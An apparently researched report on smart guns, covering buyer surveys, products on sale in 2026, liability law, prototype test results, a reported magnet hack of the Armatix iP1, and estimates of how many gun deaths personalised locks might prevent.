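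The other survey did include a question about price. A Johns Hopkins team surveyed nearly 1,500 gun owners, also online in 2016, according to KUNC's *Very Few Gun Owners Want To Buy A Smart Gun* (2019). The Trace's *Gun Owners Support Smart Guns, But Few Would Buy Them* reports that 79% wanted shops to be free to stock smart guns beside ordinary ones, but only 19% were likely to pay $300 extra for one. Johns Hopkins itself gives the second figure as 18%. An online survey can therefore produce a result nearly as unfavorable as the industry's, which answers most of the objection to web surveys, but the objection about price holds up well.

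The industry's figure was also low because its question did not ask people to assume they were buying a gun. People who never intend to buy any gun will truthfully say they are unlikely to buy a smart one. In Wolfson's survey, respondents were asked to imagine buying a handgun anyway. The NSSF sample also contained many gun owners. According to the release, 84% of owners, 60% of non-owners and 74% of all respondents doubted the technology's reliability, which is possible only if about 58% of respondents owned guns. Most Americans own none. The high share of owners lowered the result, but it cannot explain the whole gap between the surveys. Even if all the likely buyers had been non-owners, they would have made up only a third of the non-owners in the sample.

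Later polls that didn't mention a price were again favorable. In Premise's (2023) poll of 2,757 people who had signed up to answer questions on its app, 60% of gun owners were "interested", but saying so didn't commit them to buying. The answers of gun owners as a group may also matter less than those of the people who buy the most guns. Wallace cites an estimate that 3% of Americans own half the country's guns. In Wolfson's survey, only 35.5% of people with several types of gun were willing to buy a childproof one, compared with 54.9% of those who owned only handguns.

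Even so, a new company does not need most gun owners as customers. *Technologies of Violence* puts the industry's sales at $10 billion a year, so 1% of that would be $100 million. Weak demand may explain why a large manufacturer would not bother with smart guns, but it cannot explain why nobody sold any for so long.

### What is on sale in 2026

Biofire began taking orders in April 2023 and shipped its first pistols in August 2024, as Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024) records. Two other small companies have since joined it. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's report of July 2026 gives these details:

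| Pistol | How it unlocks | Price | Where to buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Biofire's website |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN or Bluetooth | $994.99 | Lodestar's website |
| Free State Sentry | Radio ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | A few partner dealers |

The board could find no sales figures for any of them. Lodestar recommends charging the LNK9 every day, although a "deep sleep" mode extends battery life to five days. No major manufacturer takes part.

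### Weighing the causes

The best-documented reason is fear that smart guns would become mandatory. Rice's group acted on that fear in the 1990s, and NRA-ILA's *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013) warned of a ban on every gun without the technology. Bearing Arms' *The Real Issue With Smart Guns That Media Keeps Missing* (2025) accepts that Biofire opposes mandates but still gives the history of mandates as the reason for distrusting smart guns. The fear was reasonable, since Smith & Wesson had promised to make every new model smart and New Jersey did pass a ban. But it explains the organised boycotts better than it explains why an ordinary owner doesn't order a smart pistol from a website.

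For that owner, doubts about reliability and price probably count for more. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 70% were worried about whether a smart gun would work. Hardly any of them could have fired one, so they were presumably judging by other gadgets. Larry Keane, the NSSF's general counsel, encouraged the comparison by mentioning dead phone batteries. In Fortune's *Smart guns* (2015), he also noted that a gunshot shakes everything around it and that the solvents guns need are "hell on electronics". Biofire did little to settle these doubts. According to Bearing Arms, it said in 2023 that it would not send pistols to the firearms journalists whose reviews many buyers trust.

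Biofire's pistol costs two to three times as much as a standard handgun, according to *Technologies of Violence*. That implies a standard price of $500 to $750 and a premium of $750 to $1,000, while four in five gun owners in the survey were not likely to pay a premium of $300. By the same arithmetic, Lodestar's premium is about $245 to $495, so its sales would be a fair test of the survey if the company ever published them.

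Smart guns are also less versatile than ordinary ones. The Maryland board thinks Biofire's pistol might be useful for defending a home but is unsuitable for hunting, police work or self-defence elsewhere. It thinks the ring-operated Sentry could suit someone who carries a gun, but not someone who needs one at home. Makers of ordinary guns have been competing to produce pistols that are easy to carry concealed. KUNC's *First commercially available 'smart guns' are available for sale in the US* (2023) calls the Biofire a large handgun, so it seems unlikely to attract buyers who want a concealable pistol.

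Police were reluctant to adopt smart guns, so companies lost both their orders and their endorsement. NSSF's *America's Love of Technology Meets Firearms in an Imperfect Union* (2013) asked why civilians should trust a gun that officers would not.

Big manufacturers had little reason to experiment. The gun industry is small and has low margins, and Fortune notes that the industry's most popular pistols are variants of a design from 1911. Smart gun start-ups had trouble raising money, since many investment funds avoid weapons and venture capitalists prefer software, which is cheaper to expand. Start-ups would normally hope to sell to an established company, but Smith & Wesson, an obvious buyer, now says it is "a manufacturing company, not a technology company".

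### Could one smart gun make the others defective?

Manufacturers also had a legal worry. The National Academies' *Owner-Authorized Handguns* records a discussion of it at a National Academy of Engineering workshop in the early 2000s. To hold a company liable under US product liability law, an injured person must show that its gun was defective, not merely dangerous. In most states, one way to do this is to show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost without spoiling the product.

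A participant imagined a company that makes 20 ordinary gun models and one smart gun in 2010. If the smart gun succeeds, could a lawyer argue that the other 20 models are defective because the company evidently knew how to make them safer?

David Fischer, a law professor at the University of Missouri, thought companies would not at first be liable for selling handguns without smart technology. He compared them to cars, which were sold with and without antilock brakes, and neither kind was considered defective. But if smart guns became very good, perhaps by 2020, people might come to expect the technology in every new handgun, and a company that still sold ordinary ones could be liable.

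Another speaker, the public-interest lawyer Arthur Bryant, described a case that makes the worry look sensible. A child wearing only a lap belt in the back of a Ford suffered brain damage in a crash. The family's lawyers pointed out that Ford was already selling cars with rear shoulder harnesses in Europe, and Ford lost a multimillion-dollar verdict.

The smart gun itself could also lead to lawsuits, either because it failed to fire for its owner or because it fired for a thief. A longer radio range makes the gun more likely to fire for both, so a lawyer could attack a short range or a long one. Keane complained that states wanted to mandate this immature technology without protecting manufacturers from the resulting claims.

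Dennis Henigan of the Brady Center argued that liability was useful for this reason. Before 1995, when the center brought the first suit over a missing gun lock, no American manufacturer sold a gun with a built-in lock. By the time of the workshop, at least seven did, although only one state required one.

Congress removed much of that pressure in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun companies from many lawsuits, especially over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The act eased the 21-model problem, because a crime victim is now less likely to win by arguing that the gun should have been smart. It also removed a reason to develop smart guns. It probably gave companies less protection against lawsuits over the smart guns themselves, since an owner whose gun failed to fire would be suing over a defect, and the version of the bill that the House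 passed in 2003 left companies liable for defective products. No big manufacturer returned to smart guns after 2005. Either the fear of lawsuits over other models was never the main obstacle, or the weaker incentive to develop smart guns offset the lower legal risk.

### The gun owners' case

The industry says it does not object to smart guns. Keane said in 2013 that the NSSF "does not oppose the development of owner authorized technology for firearms" and that individuals should decide whether to buy it. The NSSF opposes laws that would require manufacturers to make only smart guns. The NRA's position is much the same.

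The argument for this position is strong. Someone who keeps a gun for self-defence may need it only once, in the dark, with wet or injured hands, and a false rejection at that moment could be fatal. An owner with a good safe and no children at home gains little from taking that risk. The governments that promoted the technology exempted their own officers, both in the Smith & Wesson agreement and in New Jersey's law. A person alone at home has at least as good a reason to refuse a gun that might not fire as a police officer with a partner and a radio. A mandate would also raise the cost of owning any handgun. At 2026 prices the cheapest smart pistol is nearly $1,000, so some poorer buyers would be unable to afford a handgun for self-defence.

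This is a persuasive case against mandates, but it doesn't justify the treatment of the two dealers, who were offering customers the choice that the industry says it wants them to have. Fortune observed that the gun groups' rhetoric sometimes made it hard to tell that they opposed only mandates. In 2014 a small number of activists took the choice of a smart gun away from every customer of the two shops. Biofire has avoided that problem by selling only through its own website, where there is no dealer to threaten.

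## How well did smart guns work when they were tested?

Buyers of the three smart pistols now on sale would want to know how often each fails to fire for its owner and how often it fires for someone else. But the Maryland Handgun Roster Board knows of no public evaluation of smart guns since 2013, before any of the three went on sale. Most of the evidence comes from companies testing their own prototypes, and the rest from a handful of outside tests of one pistol, the Armatix iP1.

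### How each design decides whether to fire

Greene describes how the radio token worked in Colt's prototype from 2000. Squeezing the grip closed a switch, and the gun sent out a signal. The token, a wristband, replied with a code. If the code was on the gun's list, a tiny motor pulled a blocking pin out of the trigger mechanism. This took half a second, twice as long as Colt wanted.

The iGun shotgun did the same in under a quarter of a second, using a ring that needs no battery because the gun's signal powers the chip inside. The ring had to be within two inches of the stock, so that the gun would lock if someone wrenched it away. A thief who finds the ring can fire the gun, while the owner is locked out if the ring is in a drawer. A speaker at the National Academies workshop asked what happens when the hand wearing the ring is injured. The iP1's watch adds a five-digit PIN, which unlocks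 the pistol for between one and eight hours, so a stolen watch is useless once the time runs out.

Fingerprint guns put a sensor where a finger rests. On the Intelligun, a pistol from the Utah company Kodiak, the sensor sits under the middle finger, and the gun stays unlocked while the owner holds it. After three attempts by a stranger, it locks until the owner resets it. The sensor can't distinguish a stranger from an owner whose print it has misread, so three misreadings could presumably lock out the owner too. Fingerprint sensors don't work through gloves, and Kodiak needed separate versions for left-handed and right-handed shooters. Biofire's pistol also has face recognition, which gives an owner in gloves another way to unlock it.

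The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) tried to build a gun that recognised its owner's grip. Pressure sensors in the handle recorded how the hand squeezed during the first half-second of a trigger pull, and software compared the pattern with stored ones. The owner would have trained the gun by firing it ten times. This design has no token to lose, but a frightened or injured person may not grip the gun the way they did when training it.

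A PIN works with either hand, but entering it takes time and requires the user to think clearly. Lodestar's pistol accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a Bluetooth link to a phone. The phone is another token, and its battery drains with daily use.

All these designs need power, and their makers disagreed about what a gun should do without it:

| Gun | What it checks | With a dead battery |
|---|---|---|
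| iGun shotgun | Radio ring | Locks, after warning beeps that start a year or more earlier |
| Kodiak Intelligun | Fingerprint | Locks, but a mechanical key overrides the lock |
| Safe Gun Technology shotgun | Fingerprint | Locks, but the owner can attach a 9-volt battery |
| TriggerSmart prototypes | Radio tag | Lock, though the company could set them to fire |
| FN pistol | Radio ring | Fires |

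FN's pistol could fire by default, and it used battery power to disconnect the trigger when it received no valid code. If the battery died, the pistol fired like an ordinary gun, and in a home with small children the lock could fail without anyone noticing.

### What police officers asked for

FN chose this arrangement because of what officers had told researchers. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, ran the first large survey, described in *Smart Gun Technology project. Final report* (1996). The project aimed to learn what officers would value in a smart gun, rank the available technologies and demonstrate the best of them in models. More than 300 people in law enforcement returned the questionnaire, which asked them, among other things, to write down their two main concerns and two ways a smart gun could cause them problems. According to Greene, reliability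 came up almost three times as often as any other kind of concern. Sandia's first requirement was therefore that the technology "must not significantly reduce the reliability" of the gun.

The survey is good evidence of what police wanted, but it doesn't measure how well smart guns performed, because in the mid-1990s there was essentially no product for the officers to judge.

*Secure Weapon System (SWS) Smart Gun Technology, Phase I* (Rankin, 2001), FN's first report to the Justice Department, describes interviews with officers, who wanted a gun that would fire with dead batteries or an electrical fault, work in either hand and through gloves, and work for a partner who picked it up. They had no interest in limits on when or where it could fire. FN also examined how its demonstration model might fail. The battery lasted three hours. The model judged distance by ultrasound, which travels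 in a cone, and a glove or a heavy coat could block the signal. FN moved the transmitter from the wrist to a clip-on unit like a pager, and estimated that a redesigned system would run for about six years on one battery. It later replaced ultrasound with a radio ring.

### What the prototypes did

FN finished its pistols in 2006, and its tests are the best documented of any smart gun's. The goals were to recognise the owner at least 99.95% of the time, which allows one failure in 2,000, and to reject strangers at least 95% of the time. Testers fired 1,000 rounds from one pistol and 250 from each of two others. After 600 rounds, the first pistol began firing for someone it should have rejected, because a screw in the grip had worked loose and lodged in the mechanism. The testers glued the screws in place, continued, and had no further trouble.

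They also ran 150 recognition cycles across the three pistols without an error, which Greene counts as meeting FN's goals, but 150 cycles are far too few to show that. Even if all of them tested the owner, a gun that fails once in every 100 attempts would have a 22% chance of completing them without an error. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. For 150 cycles, that is 2%, forty times the failure rate FN was aiming for. FN would have needed about 6,000 cycles without an error to demonstrate a failure rate of at most one in 2,000.

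FN itself concluded that the pistol needed more work. Recognition took over 600 milliseconds, the gun behaved erratically if the user moved too fast, and a blow to its side could free the blocking pin.

Other prototypes did worse. Test firing damaged both of Colt's guns, one of them beyond repair. Smith & Wesson received nearly $3.7 million from the Justice Department and delivered two of the 50 pistols it had proposed. According to Popular Science's *A Smart Shooter?* (2005), NJIT's gun failed once in every 100 trigger pulls. The team was aiming for one failure in 10,000 and a commercial version by 2008. By 2013 NJIT was reporting that, in tests with a small group of people, the gun recognised its owner about 97% of the time and rejected 98% of strangers. These figures may not measure the same thing as the 2005 failure rate, but they show no sign of the hundredfold improvement the team wanted.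 The University of Twente in the Netherlands also worked on grip recognition, but it missed its target and never put the system into a working gun.

The most encouraging results came from iGun. Its shotgun passed a military test and a 3,000-round endurance test with heavy ammunition, and its switch survived 13,000 clicks. The only failure was when mud jammed the ordinary mechanism. However, these are the company's own results, and it had stopped work on the gun because its market research found few buyers.

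Most of these figures come from Greene's review, which involved no testing. NSSF's *U.S. Justice Dept. Agrees* (2013) complained that the review relied on company marketing materials. The complaint is partly fair because Kodiak's expected failure rate of less than one in 10,000, for example, was a forecast the company made before finishing its standard tests. But the reviewers visited seven developers and fired two of the guns, and Greene stated plainly that nobody had ever published data showing how reliable a complete smart gun was.

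### The test that never took place

The Justice Department tried to fill this gap. The National Institute of Justice's *Gun Safety Technology Challenge* invited companies to send smart guns to an Army test centre in Maryland, which would compare each with a similar gun that had no electronic lock. After reviewing documents, the Army would fire about 500 rounds from each entry, then about 100 more while looking for ways to defeat the lock. If a model passed, the Army would test six guns of that model in a harder stage, firing about 5,000 rounds from each and exposing them to extreme temperatures, rough handling and radio interference.

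The competition closed to entries in January 2016. The institute chose no winner, and the Army tested no guns. The Army's tests would have been the first rigorous comparison of guns with and without the technology, and nobody has run a replacement.

In November 2016 the department described the gun that police would want instead. The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) allows an average of one malfunction in 2,000 rounds, counting the lock and the gun together. Six pistols must each fire 10,000 rounds. The lock must not slow the officer down, must work with either hand, with or without gloves, and must make no sound and show no visible signal. The pistol must still be able to fire if the lock malfunctions or detects that someone is trying to jam it.

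These rules put the officer's safety far ahead of stopping a stranger from firing the gun. The section on the lock doesn't say how often the lock must reject the wrong person, and under its rule on jamming, interference would unlock the gun for whoever was holding it. *Obama Misfires on Mandated DOJ Smart Gun Report*, by the gun-rights group Firearms Policy Coalition, argued that the specifications essentially ruled out every smart gun on the market. That seems about right, since a fingerprint sensor on its own fails the glove rule and the coloured lights on the iP1 fail the rule on visible signals. The document says that its requirements, except those in the section on the lock, reflect what existing pistols can do.

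### The iP1 in other people's hands

The iP1 did well in its official tests. In January 2013 a laboratory in Kansas reported that three samples had met California's requirements for new handguns. California allows up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds, or one in 100, which is twenty times the police limit. A month later an iP1 fired 20 rounds for the Maryland police without a malfunction, although the users had some trouble pairing the gun with its watch.

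NRA staff secretly tested the Armatix iP1 pistol in May 2014. America's 1st Freedom's *We Test The Armatix iP1, The Not-So-Smart Gun* (2015) calls the result "disappointing at best, and alarming at worst". The testers never got through a ten-round magazine without trouble. The first pairing took 20 minutes with a professional helping, and after that the gun needed 12 seconds to start up. America's 1st Freedom says it held back the review for more than a year because readers might have taken it for opposition to the technology itself.

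The two sets of results cannot both be typical of the same gun. One malfunction in every ten rounds would mean about 60 in 600, ten times what California allows. The NRA may have had a bad sample or used unsuitable ammunition, and the samples in Kansas may have been unusually good. The NRA is also not a neutral tester. Neither test measured how often the lock itself made a mistake.

In 2017 a hacker known as Plore examined the lock. Gizmodo's *$15 Magnet Hack Turns Smart Gun Into Regular Gun* reports that Plore could use $15 worth of magnets to fire the pistol without the watch, and a $20 radio transmitter to stop it from firing for its owner. Plore also found a way to extend the radio link, so that the gun would work farther from the watch than it should. All the parts cost about $50.

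The most embarrassing of these findings is that magnets could defeat the lock. Armatix had said in 2013 that defeating it would require re-engineering the pistol's slide, and iGun had moved away from magnetic locks in 1998 because any typical magnet affected them.

Armatix told CNN that nobody had ever asked for a gun that could resist "a well prepared attacker or a skilled hacker". Gizmodo similarly argued that a criminal would find it easier to get an ordinary gun. That makes sense for a criminal looking for a gun, but less for a burglar who has already stolen an iP1 or a teenager whose parents own one.

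Commenters on a post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017) disagreed about which weakness was worst. One was worried about the owner and thought it was the jamming, since an owner whose gun is jammed finds out in the middle of an emergency, while anyone with time to prepare an attack on the lock could bring another gun. Another was worried about the thief's next victim and thought it was the magnets, because a thief could simply tape them on.

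### When does a lock make its owner worse off?

Some invented numbers show how the two error rates combine. Suppose that a million households each own one handgun, and assume that:

- in 500 of them each year, the owner pulls the trigger in a real emergency;
- 50 times a year, a child, thief or other unauthorised person tries to fire one of the guns;
- the lock stops 95% of those unauthorised attempts, which was FN's goal for its pistol;
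- an emergency shot that the lock wrongly blocks does as much harm, on average, as an unauthorised shot that it lets through;
- an ordinary gun always fires.

The lock prevents 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 unauthorised shots a year. If its false rejection rate is *r*, it also blocks 500 × *r* emergency shots a year. The two are equal when *r* = 47.5/500, or 9.5%, so these households are better off with the lock below that rate and worse off above it. At 1%, for example, the lock blocks five emergency shots a year and prevents 47.5 unauthorised ones.

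The break-even rate depends heavily on who lives in the house. Suppose instead that the million owners live alone and lock their doors, so there are only two unauthorised attempts a year. The lock then prevents 1.9 shots, and the break-even rate falls to 0.38%. A lock with a 1% false rejection rate would make these owners worse off, but one that met FN's goal of 0.05% would still help them slightly.

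The failure rate that matters is the one in an emergency. A sensor that fails 1% of the time at a shooting range might fail 10% of the time with wet hands in the dark. At that rate, it would block 50 emergency shots a year, and even the first group would be slightly worse off. Greene suggested testing guns with people under stress as well as at target practice, which would show how much the failure rates differ. The kind of failure matters too, because an owner can wipe a smudged finger and try again but can do nothing about a dead battery.

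The example also shows why engineers set much stricter targets for false rejections than for false acceptances. Emergencies are ten times as common as unauthorised attempts in the first group, so cutting false rejections by half a percentage point saves as many people as cutting false acceptances by five points. FN allowed one false rejection in 2,000 and one false acceptance in 20. The Twente team aimed for one false rejection in 10,000 and one false acceptance in ten.

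### How much resistance is reasonable?

No lock can stop everyone who has the gun on a workbench and plenty of time. New Jersey's current standard, "reasonably resistant", allows for this, unlike the 2002 wording that the iP1 failed to meet. In practice, it requires that breaking the lock take enough time, money or skill.

Some developers had already set that kind of goal. Safe Gun Technology wanted to make tampering prohibitively expensive and very slow even for a professional gunsmith. Kodiak used special screws and said that converting its pistol back to an ordinary one would take spare parts and considerable knowledge of firearms.

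Whether a gun meets the standard depends on the attacker. The iP1 would probably stop a five-year-old who found it while the watch was in another room, but it would not stop a thief who had read about the magnets. A suspect who grabbed it from an officer often wouldn't need magnets, because the watch would still be close enough to unlock it. A useful test would therefore have to specify who is attacking the lock, with what tools and for how long. The criteria published by New Jersey's commission don't specify this, and by NRA-ILA's count only five of the nine even arguably concern performance.

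When the Maryland Handgun Roster Board approved Biofire's pistol in December 2024, some members doubted the technology, and the approval meant only that the pistol complied with state rules. In its 2026 summary of such concerns, the board warned that hackers might get round electronic firing controls, or even alter them to make a gun fully automatic, and that people can easily bypass mechanical locks by removing or changing parts. It also considered the basic radio ring on the Free State pistol a weak way of tying a gun to one person. These are concerns, not test results, and the board cites no successful attack on any of the three pistols.

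The board also worried that owners would trust the lock too much. Biofire markets its pistol as one people can keep in the open in a living room, and the board doubted that keeping it there would comply with Maryland's storage rules. In the invented example, the lock let through 5% of unauthorised attempts. If owners left their guns out and unauthorised attempts became 20 times as common, there would be 1,000 a year and 50 would succeed, as many as with ordinary guns stored as before.

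## Which shootings could smart guns have prevented?

Because a smart gun still fires for its owner, even a perfect lock could prevent only shootings by people the owner had not authorised. A rough estimate of the benefit multiplies three fractions:

share of gun deaths prevented = *u* × *e* × *c*

Here *u* is the share of gun deaths in which the shooter was not authorised to use the gun, *e* is the share of unauthorised attempts that the lock stops, and *c* is the share of all guns that are smart. Better engineering raises only *e*.

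Gramlich (2026), in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, reports 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, made up of 27,593 suicides, 15,364 homicides, 636 deaths involving police, 450 accidents and 404 deaths in undetermined circumstances. These categories don't show who owned the gun, so *u* has to come from other studies.

### Suicides

*Who owned the gun in firearm suicides of men, women, and youth* (2022) used records from five states that identified the gun's owner in over 80% of gun suicides. Among men, 88% used their own gun. Among women, 52% used their own and 32% used their partner's. Among people aged 18 to 20, 42% used their own gun, as did 19% of children.

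In *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, a study of 725 suicides, men made up about 87% of those who had shot themselves. If the adult ownership rates held nationally, with 12% of men and 48% of women using someone else's gun, such guns would account for about 17% of gun suicides (0.87 × 12% + 0.13 × 48%). That is roughly 4,600 deaths a year. Smart guns would not have prevented the other 23,000, in which people used their own guns.

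The 17% is a little low because young people use other people's guns more often. But a couple who keep a pistol for protection may well authorise both partners, and leaving out women who used a partner's gun would remove about 1,100 deaths from the count. Some people stopped by a lock would try another method, but Tom Diaz of the Violence Policy Center, who called smart guns "a dumb idea" at the National Academies workshop, said other methods kill far less often.

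### Homicides

No national count of homicides seems to separate lawfully held guns from stolen or trafficked ones. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, traced 79.8% of the crime guns submitted to it in 2023 to a purchaser, but the purchaser may not have fired the gun.

The best substitute is an old survey of prisoners that the economist Philip Cook described at the workshop. Of those who had a gun when arrested, 25% had bought it from a retail dealer, 10% had stolen it, 2% had taken it from a victim, and about 30% had bought it on the street or the black market. Cook's figures don't show how the other third got their guns, and many of the prisoners may not have killed anyone. If the same percentages held for gun homicides, thieves would have committed about 1,800 of them and people who bought on the street or the black market about 4,600.

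Whether a smart gun would have stopped the street buyers depends on how hard it is to pass on the means of unlocking it. Cook gave the example of a woman with a clean record who buys a gun for a boyfriend with a criminal record. If a ring unlocks the gun, she can give him the ring too, but a gun that reads fingerprints has to be reprogrammed. *"Smart" Guns* (Cook and Leitzel, 2002) described an ideal design in which transferring the "key" would require special equipment. This would make street sales much harder, along with lawful sales such as one to a neighbour.

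A lock is also less effective against robbery than against murder. Paul Blackman of the NRA pointed out that most gun crimes involve no shots, so a robber may threaten a shopkeeper just as well with a gun that will not fire.

### Accidents

Researchers have studied accidents most closely, although these are the smallest part of the problem. Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues (2003), in *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, examined all 117 such deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998. They applied written rules to what was known about the victim, shooter, weapon and circumstances, and classed each death as preventable, possibly preventable or not preventable by each of three devices. A personalized gun would have prevented 43 deaths (37%), an indicator showing the gun was loaded would have prevented 23, and a device that blocks firing when the magazine is out would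 have prevented five. Deaths involving children were about three times as likely to be preventable by at least one device.

The study also projected that 442 deaths might have been prevented nationwide in 2000 if every gun had been equipped with all three devices. Smart guns alone might have prevented about 365 of them.

Even the 37% is uncertain. If the 117 deaths were a random sample of the country, the margin of error would put the figure between about 28% and 46%, but they came from only one state and one city. The coding also assumes that the lock works and that the owner has not authorised the shooter.

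An earlier government study, GAO's *Accidental Shootings*, found that a childproof device could have prevented only 8% of 107 accidental deaths from 1988 and 1989. That figure counts only shootings by children under six, whereas a smart gun should also stop a 15-year-old. In *Unintentional firearm deaths* (2010), someone other than the victim fired the gun in 49% of the 363 deaths covered, and 81% of those shooters were under 25.

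Deaths may also differ from injuries, which are much more common. Fewer than 3% of the incidents in *Unintended shootings in a large metropolitan area* (2003) were fatal. Where the cause was known, only 14% involved a child's access to the gun, while 74% involved mishandling, which a smart gun does not prevent when its owner is the one handling it.

Nobody seems to have published a later estimate for smart guns alone. Applying Vernick's 37% to the 854 accidental and undetermined deaths of 2024 gives about 310. With the estimates for suicide and homicide, the picture for a perfect lock on every gun in the country looks like this:

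| Kind of death | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths a perfect lock might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide with own gun | about 23,000 | 0 |
| Suicide with someone else's gun | about 4,600 | up to 4,600 |
| Homicide with a stolen or street-bought gun | about 6,500 | 1,800 to 6,500 |
| Homicide with any other gun | about 8,900 | few |
| Accidental or undetermined | 854 | about 310 |
| Involving police | 636 | few |

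The right-hand column adds up to between 6,700 and 11,400 deaths, so *u* is roughly 15% to 26%. The estimates in the homicide rows are the weakest, and better data could change the range considerably.

### How slowly a rule on new guns works

Those figures assume that every gun is smart. Everytown puts the number of guns already in civilian hands at about 393 million. According to *NICS Update* (2026), the gun industry's trade association estimates that shops ran at least 14.6 million background checks for gun sales in 2025.

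Suppose a national law required every gun sold in a shop to be smart from tomorrow, each check meant one new gun, and nobody threw an old one away. After *n* years the smart share would be 14.6*n* / (393 + 14.6*n*). With *e* at 95%, the goal that FN set for its pistol, the formula gives:

| Years after the law | Share of guns that are smart (*c*) | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 230 to 400 |
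| 10 | 27% | 1,700 to 3,000 |
| 27 | 50% | 3,200 to 5,500 |

After ten years, then, a complete national mandate with a good lock would be preventing 4% to 7% of gun deaths. That would save many lives, but annual gun homicides also fell by nearly 4,300 from 2022 to 2024, when hardly anyone owned a smart gun.

Changing the assumptions about the stock shifts the dates by years rather than decades. The Trace (2023) notes that a well-kept gun can last a century or more, while others rust, break or are destroyed by police. If 1% of guns disappeared every year, smart guns would make up half the stock after 24 years instead of 27. If Americans already own 500 million guns, as *Armed American Citizens Own Over 500 Million Guns* (America's 1st Freedom) maintains, it would take 34 years.

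New Jersey's mandate would have worked even more slowly, because it covered only handguns, which made up about 60% of the new guns supplied to the US market in 2023. The state also now has one of the country's lowest gun death rates, at 4.0 per 100,000 people compared with 12.8 nationally.

For crime, the formula may be too pessimistic. Cook said newer handguns make up a far larger share of the handguns criminals use than of all handguns, and ATF reports that police recover many crime guns soon after their last known retail sale. But Lois Mock of the Justice Department's research institute warned the workshop that a mandate would make ordinary guns more valuable to criminals, who might burgle more homes to get them.

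For suicides and accidents at home, it is probably too optimistic because it treats each death as tied to one particular gun. A teenager who finds the smart pistol locked can pick up the old revolver beside it. Cook estimated that the average gun-owning household has five guns. If 27% of guns were smart and they were distributed at random, only about one in 700 five-gun households would have no ordinary gun.

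Without a mandate, the number of shootings prevented would depend as much on who bought smart guns as on how many were sold. Cassandra Crifasi, who worked on the Johns Hopkins survey, told KUNC that safe storage was already "really common" among owners who said they were likely to buy one. Smart guns would help most in homes where guns are not stored safely. *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* (Wilson, Mintz and colleagues, 2023) found that the guns in these deaths had often been kept loaded and unlocked, commonly in a nightstand or elsewhere near a bed.

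### Would smart guns make people careless?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety device makes you feel protected. In *Smart Guns/Foolish Legislators*, Leonardatos, Blackman and Kopel (2001) applied the idea to a country with 20 million smart guns and 250 million ordinary ones. People used to guns that lock themselves might handle ordinary guns carelessly, or fail to tell the two kinds apart. The three disagreed about gun control. Leonardatos, a law enforcement officer, wanted much stricter laws, Blackman worked for the NRA, and Kopel was the think-tank analyst who later criticised New Jersey's trigger clause.

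Their numbers show why the risk is higher while only some guns are smart. Smart guns would be about 7% of all guns, so on Vernick's figures they would prevent at most about 3% of accidental deaths. If carelessness raised the remaining deaths by 3%, that gain would be gone. If every gun were smart, it would take a 58% rise in the remaining deaths to cancel the gain.

Diaz also worried that smart guns would attract people who would otherwise own no gun, much as filter tips had reassured smokers. These new owners could still shoot themselves, because their guns would recognise them as authorised users. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board fears "a false sense of security" and adds that people might buy more guns because each smart model suits only a narrow use.

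Nobody appears to have studied how owners of smart guns store them, so this is conjecture. There is some reason to doubt that storage would get much worse, since fewer than half of gun owners in the Johns Hopkins survey stored all their guns safely to begin with. Charles Moose, a Maryland police chief, admitted at the workshop that he left his own gun unlocked at night in case he needed it quickly. For an owner like him, a smart gun would be an improvement, because he could hardly store it less safely. The danger is greater among the careful owners Crifasi described, who are also the most likely to buy smart guns and might stop keeping a pistol in a safe because it has its own lock.

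### Guns that judge the shot

Limiting *who* can fire a gun would not prevent most gun deaths, so some writers have proposed limiting *what* it can shoot at. Optics and target-tracking software already help soldiers aim, and the "limited-target" firearm that Al-Ali proposes in Verfassungsblog would adapt them to block shots at prohibited targets. Al-Ali suggests that governments first fund the technology and buy the guns, then perhaps require it in all new civilian and military guns once it has proved reliable.

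He answers the objection that a determined killer would find another weapon by arguing that many unlawful shootings come from panic or fatigue. If a frightened soldier's rifle detects a child and locks, the soldier is unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child deliberately. This argument is persuasive for soldiers, but less so for someone who has planned a school shooting for weeks and can look for an older gun.

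The 2021 proposal *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, by Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues, asks for much more than target recognition. Their AI would have to establish what the person holding the gun intends, and whether the shot is ethically permissible. For the second judgement they turned the doctrine of double effect, a traditional justification for killing in self-defence, into formal logic. Roughly, an act with a bad effect is permissible if:

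- the act is not forbidden in itself, and its good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad;
- the person intends only the good effects and does not use the bad ones as a means;
- the person would rather not have to do it at all.

In the first of two simulations on a laptop, the program proved in under a second that it must lock a murderer's gun. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that police were allowed to shoot him. Leonardatos and colleagues, writing about a different lock, noted that three seconds is longer than a typical gunfight. Faster computers can fix the delay, but the harder problem is that the program reasoned from statements in formal logic about what people know and intend. A real gun would have to infer those things from a camera or microphone during a shooting.

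Recognising the target is easier but less useful for deciding whether to block a shot. Software that locked the gun whenever it identified a child would stop a police officer from firing at a 15-year-old with a rifle, which would be a false rejection. It would also let a man shoot his wife, because an adult in a dark kitchen looks much the same whether she lives there or has broken in. Whether a shot is lawful depends on the situation, most of which a camera image doesn't show.

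Bringsjord and colleagues also considered gunmen whose weapons carry no AI. They proposed placing sensors across a whole city to detect people on their way to an attack. That might work, but it is surveillance, not a restriction built into the gun. To keep hackers from removing the AI, they proposed putting its ethical controls in unchangeable hardware, but conceded that this needed longer discussion.

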